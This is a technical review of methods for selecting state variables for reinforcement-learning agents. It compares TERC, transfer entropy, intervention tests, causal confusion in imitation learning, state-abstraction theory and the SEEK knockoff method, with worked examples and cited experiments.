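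Memory can also make a variable predict an action without causing it. For example, an agent might see an arrow at the start of a corridor, remember it, and turn in that direction at the far end. If the agent walks along the wall on the side where it will turn, its position predicts the turn. The arrow is out of view by then, so position gets a high score even if the agent decides from memory alone.

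Cruise control gives a more extreme example. A simple controller keeps a running total of the difference between the target speed and the actual speed, and opens the throttle in proportion to that total. Speed is the controller's only input, and the total is its memory. The throttle setting $T$ therefore changes at a rate proportional to the current speed error. Over a record of length $L$, the average product of the setting and its rate of change is

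$$\frac{1}{L}\int_0^L T\,\frac{dT}{dt}\,dt = \frac{T(L)^2 - T(0)^2}{2L}.$$

Since the throttle can only open so far, this average approaches zero as the record gets longer. The throttle is then uncorrelated with the speed, the only variable the controller measures. If the two are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is also zero. But the throttle closely follows the slope of the road, because climbing takes more power. If the record includes the slope, the slope will wrongly appear to be the controller's main input.

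*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that such patterns are typical of control systems, whose purpose is to hold some variable constant. Variables with a strong causal connection can have correlations indistinguishable from zero, while others with no direct connection have very high ones. The patterns persist when the system's parameters change. Many methods of causal analysis assume *faithfulness*, roughly that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent, and Kennaway concludes that none of these methods applies to control systems. Many reinforcement-learning agents, including one that balances a pole, are control systems.

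### Does transfer entropy measure a flow?

Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield argue in *Information Flows?* (Physical Review Letters, 2016) that transfer entropy can mislead even when an analyst knows every probability exactly. They define an information flow from one process to another as information in the second process caused solely by the first process's past.

The first example from James and colleagues has two series of bits. $X$ is a new coin flip at every step. $Y$ starts at random, then changes value after every step on which $X$ is 1 and stays the same otherwise. Neither the past of $X$ alone nor the past of $Y$ alone gives any information about the next value of $Y$, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is therefore 1 bit, which suggests that a bit flows from $X$ to $Y$ at every step. But an observer who starts with the past of $X$ and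 then learns the past of $Y$ also gains 1 bit, so one could equally well credit the bit to $Y$. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither series alone and that transfer entropy overestimates the flow.

They trace the error to the common belief that conditioning only removes information, when it can also add synergy.

The example can also describe a policy with memory. Suppose a light is on at random half the time, and an agent reverses its previous push when the light is on and repeats it otherwise. If the recorded state includes the light but not the previous push, the light's removal score is zero, although the agent uses it at every step. If the state includes both, each scores 1 bit. So memory can hide a variable the agent uses, as well as make an unused one look important.

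Part of this critique was already known. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) explains that transfer entropy adds synergy to unique information in Gaussian systems, so the problem is not limited to exclusive or. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) discusses transfer from several sources at once and compares it to cryptography, where the key alone gives no information about the message. Defenders of transfer entropy reply that modern algorithms for reconstructing networks build up a set of sources, conditioning on those already in it, and interpret the set as a whole rather than crediting each source separately. *Bits from Biology* notes that searching for every combination of this kind usually takes too long.

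James and colleagues object to interpreting transfer entropy as a mechanism, not to using it as a measure of reduced uncertainty. On that reading, their critique applies less to TERC's selection rule than to its vocabulary. The rule looks for a set of variables, and in the example with the light it would correctly keep both the light and the previous push. The word "transferred", which Westphal and colleagues kept in 2026, is harder to defend. The light and the previous push each score 1 bit, but the action has only 1 bit of entropy, so the scores can't be separate amounts that moved from each variable to the action.

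*Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), an online notebook entry, raises the more basic doubt that measures of this kind ignore *confounding*, in which a common cause makes two variables move together. The writer is less confident of this objection because work by Maxim Raginsky connects a close relative of transfer entropy with causal graphs. Still, confounding describes the problem with pooled data and with memory well. The version of the policy and the contents of the agent's memory both influence the action and are related to the state variables, but neither is recorded.

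### Changing one input at a time

An analyst who can run the policy has a more direct test. For a policy $\pi$ without memory, the analyst takes a recorded state, replaces the value $x_i$ with some other value $x_i'$, leaves the rest of the state alone, and compares the action probabilities. One way to average the result over many states is

$$D_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a|x_i,x_{\setminus i}) - \pi(a|x_i',x_{\setminus i})\right|\right].$$

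This is 0 if the change never affects the action probabilities, and 1 if every change replaces one certain action with another. The test needs only the policy, not a simulator of its environment. It gives a different answer from the records in each of the earlier cases:

| Variable | Evidence from the records | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| $X_4$, the ignored copy | May be selected | None |
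| Position of a cart that never nears an end | Score of zero | The push changes if the new position is near an end |
| Motor temperature in pooled data | 0.531 bits | None in either version |
| Position of an agent that remembers an arrow | High score | None, if the memory stays the same |

Déletang and colleagues carried out such tests by altering the environment. In one experiment, a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way the agent should turn at the end. An agent with internal memory and one without both turned correctly on at least about 98% of runs. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side, so that its position stored the answer. Records of the two agents looked alike, and position predicted the turn for both.

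The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall when it was partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the other agent, that probability fell to 0.107 when the cue was grass and 0.004 when it was sand.

In another maze, a reward pill lay at the left or right end and the floor was grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A only in mazes where the type of floor matched the side of the pill, and agent B in mazes with every combination. They then estimated the following probabilities from 1,000 runs:

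| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, floor and pill matched | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researchers put the pill on the left, whatever the floor | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researchers lay the floor that agent A associates with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A's actions depended on the floor, and agent B's depended on the pill's location. In the matched mazes, the floor and the pill's location each determine the other, so TERC could select either variable for either agent.

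Changing one input at a time can also miss redundant variables. If a policy takes a majority vote of three identical sensors, changing any one reading leaves the action the same, so $D_i$ is zero for all three. To detect their influence by changing one reading, the analyst would have to start from states in which the sensors already disagree.

The analyst can combine the two approaches by feeding the policy randomly generated states instead of recorded ones, giving every combination of values some chance of occurring. For a policy without memory that sees only the listed variables, a removal score is then positive exactly when changing that variable alters the action probabilities in at least some states. All three sensors in the majority vote have positive scores under this method. The formula for the score does not change, but the data now support a causal conclusion because the analyst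 chose the inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data?

However, many of these inputs could never occur. An analyst can only separate the effect of $X_1$ from that of its copy by giving them different values. If the analyst changes a pole's recorded angle but not the recorded position of its tip, the resulting state is physically impossible. The network was not trained on such states, so its response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

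Researchers who explain predictive models with Shapley values have argued about this for years. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the disagreement with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model, fitted to survey data on 25,535 people, uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). A method that changes inputs independently gives BMI no credit, while one that fills in unknown inputs from the correlations in the data gives it some, as with $X_2$ in Beechey and colleagues' function, which never uses that variable.

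TERC would give the same result as the first method here, but its selection reflects the variables the model uses only if the recorded data include the model's real inputs and no exact substitutes for them.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent changes and the correlation-based method depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they modelled a bank's loan decisions and let each applicant improve their features one at a time, in the order that an explanation ranked them. The predicted risk of default fell far more when applicants followed rankings from independent changes than when they followed rankings from the correlation-based method. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The correlation-based method found more of the 40 genes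 because it gave some of the credit to correlated genes that the lasso had passed over.

Researchers still disagree about whether to change features independently of one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend this in almost every case, while Aas and colleagues object that it tests a model on inputs that never occur in the data. It also describes a compromise that allows only plausible combinations of feature values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) asks whether a feature should count as an input at all if changing it has no effect.

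Explaining a policy is more like the loan example than the gene example, since the aim is to understand one particular function. The compromise also has a drawback, because allowing only plausible combinations rules out the one experiment that can distinguish two copies of a variable. If a program calculates both copies from a single measurement, they will never differ, so it doesn't matter in practice which one the policy uses. But if they come from separate sensors, one sensor will eventually fail and produce the "impossible" input, so the engineer ought to test it. Changes to the environment, like pushing an agent across a corridor, avoid the objection because the agent only sees things that its environment can produce.

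### Agents that rely on the wrong cue

The distinction matters because trained agents often don't rely on the variables their designers had in mind. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to copy recorded actions, usually a human expert's. *Causal confusion* occurs when the agent learns to respond to something that merely accompanies the expert's actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard example of a self-driving car that can see the brake indicator on its dashboard. The light is usually on when the driver brakes, because the driver was already braking a moment earlier. The car may therefore learn to brake when the light is on instead of when there is a hazard.

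Suppose the driver brakes half the time and repeats the previous step's action 95% of the time. The indicator light then gives 0.714 bits of information about the driver's next action. If the record describes the hazards completely, the light's removal score is still zero. But if the camera misses some hazards, the light partly makes up for the missing information, and TERC would select it from the driver's records even though the driver never looks at it. TERC might also select the light from the confused car's records, where that selection would be correct.

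An analysis of records can easily identify the wrong cause, as a robot experiment in *CUPID* (2025) shows. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to appear with horizontal pulls. When every test had a white background, the trained robot succeeded only 44% of the time, because it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. The researchers then estimated how each demonstration affected the robot's performance, found the ones responsible, and rebalanced the data, after which success rose to 84%.

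*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same test and adds a comparison with Demo-SCORE, a method that trains classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones. Demo-SCORE appeared to identify the stacked book, instead of the background, as the cause of the failures. This is expected of a predictive method. Like the position of a cart that never leaves the centre, the background had an effect but did not vary. It was white in every test, so it carried no information about which attempts would fail.

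Causal confusion remains common in current robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. They list driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, policies that repeat their own last action, and general-purpose robot models that link actions to camera angles and ignore instructions. They also note that one earlier paper rejects the causal explanation and attributes the failures to feedback, in which a learner's own mistakes lead it into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. They write that under either explanation, each case has so far needed its own remedy or more demonstrations from an expert, which are expensive.

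In Guo and colleagues' own case, a large robot model proposes an action $b$ and a small network learns to correct it. The network is trained to predict the human operator's action minus $b$. If the network can see $b$, it can cancel it out. For any policy $f(b,\text{scene})$, the correction $f - b$ turns the robot's total action into $f$, so learning the best correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, and the large model's ability is not used. Guo and colleagues prove this equivalence and hide $b$ from the small network. In a real socket-insertion task, their system raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

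The proof assumes that the small network can represent any function, so it doesn't show that a real network must end up cancelling $b$. The improvement compares the whole system with the uncorrected model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding $b$. But the case is a useful warning about selecting variables by their scores. The action $b$ is part of the training target, so it can help predict the target, and changing it changes the target. It would pass both kinds of test, but Guo and colleagues still had good reason to leave it out.

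Other recent remedies are meant to control which observations the learner uses. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns a causal graph together with the policy. Its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, so testing every subset is infeasible. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the learner's attention.

Agents that learn from reward can make a similar mistake, called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, an agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022, in work summarised by *The Veto Variable* (2026). Agent A in the maze with the pill fits this description, since it walked competently to the end that the floor indicated. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that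 the 2022 definition is only partly formal because it doesn't specify how low the agent's reward must be.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case *regret*. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable. In experiments on generated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied environments pursued the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

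This difference arises because average reward gives almost no weight to the few mazes where the two cues disagree. Average information gives them almost no weight either, so removal scores can miss the problem. Suppose the floor indicates the pill's side correctly in 99.9% of training mazes. An agent that follows the floor loses only 0.1% of the average reward, but it loses all of the reward in the worst maze. In records from the training mazes, the floor's removal score is 0.011 bits, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with TERC's estimator. If the analyst ran the same agent in mazes where the floor was wrong half the time, the floor's score would rise to 1 bit and the pill's would stay at zero.

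## Can an agent learn a good policy from the selected variables alone?

An engineer who has used TERC to shorten a state will usually want to train a new agent on the remaining variables. A sufficient set contains enough information for the new agent to reproduce the old one's behaviour, and so earn the same reward. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover that behaviour. It may need to predict rewards and future states to do so, and TERC doesn't use rewards or future states to score variables.

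One way to avoid the problem is to train the new network to copy the recorded actions instead of learning from reward. If the deleted variables carried $\delta$ bits per action and an episode lasts $T$ steps, the chain rule gives a total loss of $T\delta$ bits per episode. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a limit on the lost reward:

$$|J - J_S| \le G\sqrt{\frac{T\delta\ln 2}{2}}.$$

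$J$ is the first agent's expected total reward, $J_S$ is that of an ideal copy, and $G$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. In a 500-step Cart Pole episode, a loss of 0.001 bits per action could make $J_S$ lower than $J$ by up to 42% of $G$, and a loss of 0.00001 bits by up to 4%. These are worst cases, and most copies would do much better. For a loss of 0.03 bits, about the smallest that TERC's selection rule could detect in the near-copy example, the bound gives no guarantee.

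### Policy irrelevance

In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) call a variable *policy irrelevant* if some optimal policy chooses the same action whatever the variable's value. But they show that an agent that learns without such a variable may fail to find the optimal policy.

Their example is a task with two steps, two state variables and two actions. We call the variables *stage* (first or second) and *branch* (rich or poor), and the actions *wait* and *grab*.

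| State | Reward for waiting | Reward for grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, either branch | 0, then the rich branch | 1, then the poor branch |
| Second stage, rich branch | 3 | 3 |
| Second stage, poor branch | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to wait and then grab, which earns a total of 3. Grabbing twice earns only 2. An agent can follow the best plan by looking at the stage alone, so the branch is policy irrelevant. If a trained agent follows this plan and episodes start in either branch equally often, the branch has a removal score of zero and TERC keeps only the stage.

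Suppose a new agent sees only the stage and learns by *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The agent can't tell the two second-stage states apart, so it gives them the same value. If a fraction $w$ of its second-stage visits are to the rich branch, grabbing at the second stage appears to be worth $3w + (1-w) = 1 + 2w$. At the first stage, waiting then appears to be worth $0 + 1 + 2w$ and grabbing $1 + 1 + 2w$. Grabbing appears better by 1 whatever the value of $w$, so more experience does not help. The agent ends up with a total reward of 2, although a policy that uses only the stage can earn 3.

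A learning method that credits the first action with the whole episode's reward would avoid this mistake, because it would compare 3 with 2 directly. The mistake comes from combining a reduced state with estimates of the next state's value.

Randomness in the first agent's actions sometimes reveals the missing variable. An agent that chooses actions at random, with probabilities based on how much their values differ, would grab and wait equally often in the rich branch but favour grabbing in the poor one. If it visited both branches, the branch variable would get a positive score. But if waiting in the rich branch gave a reward of 2 instead of 3, grabbing would be better by 1 in both branches. The agent would then choose each action with the same probability in both, so the branch variable would again score zero and the new agent would fail as before.

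Jong and Stone solve this by using the reduced state only inside an *option*, a temporary policy that the agent can start and stop. The option ignores the irrelevant variables while it runs. When it ends, it receives a bonus equal to the main agent's estimate of the value of the state it has reached. The main agent still sees every variable, so it can learn to avoid options that perform badly. Optimal behaviour therefore remains possible, but an engineer can't remove the sensors for the irrelevant variables because the main agent still uses them.

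Options also allow a variable to be irrelevant in only part of a task. In the Taxi task, an agent picks up a passenger at one of four places and drops them off at another. The destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. TERC's score averages over both phases, so it would keep the destination throughout. To find the states where a variable is irrelevant, Jong and Stone ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and tested whether the same action was best for every value of the variable. They justify this much training by reusing the result in similar tasks.

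### Which reduced states guarantee convergence?

Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman set out a general theory of *state abstractions*, which treat several states as one, in 2006. Deleting a variable is a special case that merges all states that differ only in that variable. The same researchers restate their results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formal definitions. An action's *value* is the expected total reward from taking it and then following a given policy.

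| Abstraction | Merged states must share | Result of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{model}$ | The reward for every action, and the chances of reaching each merged state | Optimal policy |
| $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | The value of every action under every policy | Optimal policy |
| $\phi_{Q^*}$ | The value of every action under optimal play | Optimal policy |
| $\phi_{a^*}$ | The best action and its value | May not converge, but the policy is optimal |
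| $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | The best action | May converge to a worse policy |

Any abstraction that meets one condition in the table also meets those below it. Merging the two branches meets only the last condition, because grabbing is a best action in both branches but its value is 3 in one and 1 in the other.

In *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, Westphal and colleagues cite part 1 of Theorem 4 in the 2006 paper for their claim that their target set has "assured convergence". Part 1 doesn't support the claim because it covers only the first three abstractions. If the first agent is optimal and deterministic, a set that predicts its actions satisfies only the condition for the last abstraction, and only in the states the agent visits. Part 3 applies instead, and it allows Q-learning to end with a suboptimal policy.

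*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* has a related ambiguity. One table lists a value loss of zero for $\phi_{\pi^*}$, but according to a theorem a page later, such abstractions do not always preserve the optimal policy. Both can be true if the table refers to the best policy that the reduced state can express and the theorem refers to the policy an agent finds by solving the reduced problem.

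Walsh, Li and Littman illustrate the differences with a grid world that has four variables: the horizontal position $X$, the vertical position $Y$, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour, but doing so never helps. Preserving the value of every action requires $X$, $Y$ and the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for a useless action. Preserving the best action and its value requires $X$ and $Y$. Preserving only the best action requires just $X$, but an agent that plans with $X$ alone gets a suboptimal policy.

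TERC could come closer to a guarantee by targeting the first agent's estimated action values instead of its actions. If those estimates were exact and the records covered every state, a sufficient set would meet the $\phi_{Q^*}$ condition, and part 1 of the theorem would apply. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) uses the theorem this way, after proving that its abstraction preserves the values. For TERC, the records would have to include the poor branch, which a well-trained agent never enters at the second stage. The true scores could also be infinite, as with deterministic continuous policies, because action values are continuous and fully determined by the state.

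Learning can still succeed without a guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Q-learning with two rounds of memory succeeded against Tit-For-3-Tats, although the opponent's next move depends on three. However, this is evidence from only one task. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) warn in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that guarantees for model-based learning and guarantees for abstraction can't simply be combined when the agent observes only merged states.

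### The first agent's blind spots

TERC selects the variables that a particular agent's behaviour depends on, so it can miss variables that a better agent would need. Suppose an agent can leave a building through an open exit for a reward of 1, or through a locked door for a reward of 5. The door opens with one of eight codes, and a sign displays the correct one at the start of each episode. If the agent's early attempts at the door fail before it has learned to read the sign, it may settle on always using the open exit. The sign then has a removal score of zero, so TERC deletes it.

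Without the sign, a new agent that gets one guess at the code can expect only $5/8 = 0.625$ from the door, so its optimal policy is to take the exit, which was a mistake for the first agent. Comparing the two agents' rewards would not reveal the problem, because both earn 1.

Selecting variables can also make an agent's reliance on a wrong cue permanent. In the maze where the floor indicated the pill's location, TERC might keep the floor among the agent's inputs and remove the pill. Training a new agent in mazes without that pattern would normally correct the error, but an agent that can't see the pill can't learn to follow it.

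When Walsh and colleagues transfer an abstraction from several solved tasks to a new one, they keep every variable that was relevant in *any* of the solved tasks. An analyst could take a similar precaution by training several agents on the full state and keeping every variable that TERC selects for any of them. If one agent in three learns to use the sign, the chance that none of five independently trained agents does is about 13%. This requires four more full training runs and produces a longer list, which may include several copies of the same variable.

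### Starting from reward

Other methods look for variables that predict reward, so they don't rely on a trained agent's choices. The simplest version selects variables that predict the immediate reward, but an agent also needs variables that affect later rewards.

*New Feature Selection Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Hachiya and Sugiyama, 2010) addresses this by selecting features by the conditional mutual information between the states and the returns, which are the rewards added up over time. This resembles TERC's score with the return in place of the action, and it can detect a variable whose effect on reward is delayed. However, returns depend on what the agent does afterwards. If the records come from an agent that always uses the open exit, the return is always 1 and the sign carries no information about it. Selecting by return therefore requires records of varied behaviour, though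 they don't have to come from a good policy.

*Tree-based Variable Selection for Dimensionality Reduction of Large-scale Control Systems* (Castelletti, Galelli and colleagues) traces delayed effects backwards one step at a time. Its algorithm first selects the variables that predict the immediate reward. It then selects those that predict the next values of these variables, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones.

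The paper's example is an agent that has to reach the right-hand side of a square. If the agent can move directly left, right, up or down, only its horizontal position matters. If it instead moves in the direction it is facing, its orientation matters too. The control that turns the agent doesn't affect the immediate reward, but changes the orientation, which affects the reward at the next step. The algorithm therefore keeps that control as well, and discards only the vertical position.

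Castelletti and colleagues prove that this backward search preserves the optimal value function if each selection step is exact. But an exact search may not shorten the state much, because it keeps every variable that influences reward, even slightly. Their practical version ranks variables with ensembles of regression trees and keeps those that contribute most. They report that it made good policies much easier to learn in preliminary tests on a two-wheeled balancing robot and a model of the Tono Dam in Japan.

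### Sequential knockoffs

Laber and coauthors use the same backward search in their sequential knockoffs algorithm, SEEK, and add statistical control of false selections. They call a set of variables $S$ a *sufficient state* if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[R|\mathcal{X},A] = \mathbb{E}[R|S,A],$$
$$I(S';\mathcal{X}_{\setminus S}|S,A) = 0.$$

$R$ is the immediate reward and $S'$ contains the values of the variables in $S$ one step later. The first condition requires $S$ to predict the average reward as well as the full state does, and the second requires $S$ to predict $S'$ as well as the full state does. The researchers prove that when both conditions hold, some optimal policy depends only on $S$, and the reduced process is still a Markov decision process, so ordinary learning algorithms apply to it. The two conditions closely match $\phi_{model}$, the strictest abstraction in the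 table. In the waiting and grabbing task, they require $S$ to include both the stage and the branch.

Their 20-variable example shows why the search needs several rounds. Variable 1 affects the immediate reward, and variable 2 affects the next value of variable 1. Variables 3 to 11 each depend on their own past but never influence the reward, and variables 12 to 20 are pure noise. The table lists the set that each method selected most often in 20 simulations:

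| Method | Variables selected |
|---|---|
| Predict the immediate reward only | 1 |
| Predict the reward and the whole next state | 1 to 11 |
| SEEK | 1 and 2 |

Predicting only the reward misses variable 2. If the target is the whole next state, variables 3 to 11 are kept because each helps predict its own next value. SEEK first looks for predictors of the reward and finds variable 1, then looks for predictors of variable 1 and finds variable 2. It needs at most as many rounds as there are variables, whereas checking every subset of 20 variables would take more than a million tests.

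At each round, SEEK compares the real variables with *knockoffs*, artificial variables that imitate the correlations among the real ones but have no connection to the outcome once the real ones are known. It keeps a variable if its importance exceeds its knockoff's by a large enough margin. Knockoffs provide a fairer comparison than TERC's random variable, which is unrelated to the rest of the state. To reduce the effect of correlated steps, SEEK also divides the records into subsets of widely spaced steps, runs the selection on each, and combines the results by vote.

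The researchers applied SEEK to hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The records contained 47 variables, and the task was to choose doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. SEEK kept three variables, two of which measured urine output. The policy learned from these three had an estimated total reward of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for a policy that used all 47. Neither policy was tested on patients, so the figures depend on how well the researchers could estimate the outcomes of decisions that doctors didn't make.

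SEEK's guarantees are also limited to large samples, and they assume that the dependence between a state and later states fades quickly. The proof that the smallest sufficient state is unique assumes that any state can follow any state and action. Exact copies of a variable violate this assumption, and so do stacked readings, because today's newest reading is always tomorrow's second newest. This is an important gap because stacking is one of the practices that motivated the method. Sequential deletion with exact scores handles exact copies.

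A sufficient state can also be larger than an agent needs. If the weather adds to the reward regardless of what the agent does, SEEK keeps the weather because it predicts reward. TERC drops it if it never affects the agent's choice. A new agent can then safely learn without it, provided the weather is unrelated to the rest of the task.

### Representations that are sufficient for control

Researchers face the same problem when they train a network to compress images or other large observations. Many methods choose the compressed version by maximising some form of mutual information. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked which of these objectives preserve enough information to learn and represent an optimal policy. They found that it is enough to preserve the information that the current state and action contain about the next state, but two other popular objectives can lose information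 that the policy needs.

One of these objectives measures only how well the current state predicts the next state, and ignores the action. Suppose an agent collecting data flips a switch at random on half the steps. The switch's next position is then independent of its current one, so this objective gives no reason to represent the switch, even if the agent's reward depends on it.

The other objective preserves information about which action led from one state to the next. For example, a car that drives at random while it collects data can't change the traffic lights, so the lights don't help to identify its last action. A representation that leaves them out can get a perfect score on this objective, even though an agent can't use it to drive safely.

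Westphal and colleagues cite this work as a warning about learned representations, but the warning applies equally to TERC's target. An optimal agent's actions show which variables are sufficient to *represent* its policy, but not which are sufficient to *learn* it.

More recent work has also moved towards selecting state variables by their effect on reward. *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation* (2025) does this for systems that learn to recommend items from past records. A separate policy first learns to keep only the parts of the state that have a causal effect on reward, which the paper uses as a measure of user satisfaction. The method then learns a compact representation from those parts.

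Variables that contain the right information may still not be enough for an agent to learn a good policy. In *Beyond Information Sufficiency*, Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger (2026) trained a robot arm to reach targets using either joint angles or positions in space. Both descriptions had nine numbers and in theory carried equivalent information, but the choice between them affected learning. Information measures can't detect such a difference, because they don't change when one description is an exact recoding of another. For the same reason, TERC can choose between an angle and its sine and cosine only by the number of variables.

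### Requirements and costs

| Method | What it needs first | What an exact result guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERC | An agent trained on the full state | The variables can reproduce that agent's behaviour | It inherits the agent's blind spots |
| Jong and Stone | Many solved runs of a similar task | Optimal behaviour remains possible with options | The main agent still needs every variable |
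| Hachiya and Sugiyama | Records of states and returns | The variables predict the recorded returns | Returns depend on the policy that produced them |
| Castelletti and colleagues | Records of single steps and rewards | The variables preserve the optimal value function | An exact search keeps even trivial influences |
| SEEK | Records of single steps and rewards | The variables form a smaller decision process with the same optimum | It assumes that no state variable is an exact copy |

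If nobody has yet trained an agent, TERC requires a first training run on the full state, so it can't help with a task that is too large to learn that way. Requiring a trained agent is easier to justify when one already exists, or when the designer can train one on a small version of the task and reuse the selected variables on larger versions. Walsh and colleagues make the same argument for abstractions that require the optimal values.

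Castelletti and colleagues' method and SEEK can work from existing records, including those of a human operator, but the records must be varied enough to show how actions affect reward. Guo and Brunskill (2017), in *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*, use an algorithm that selects features while it explores, rather than in a separate stage. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the amount of experience it needs depends on how many variables influence each *necessary* feature, not on that number for all features. This addresses the training burden that TERC leaves in place, but it requires a task whose dynamics break down into separate relationships between variables.
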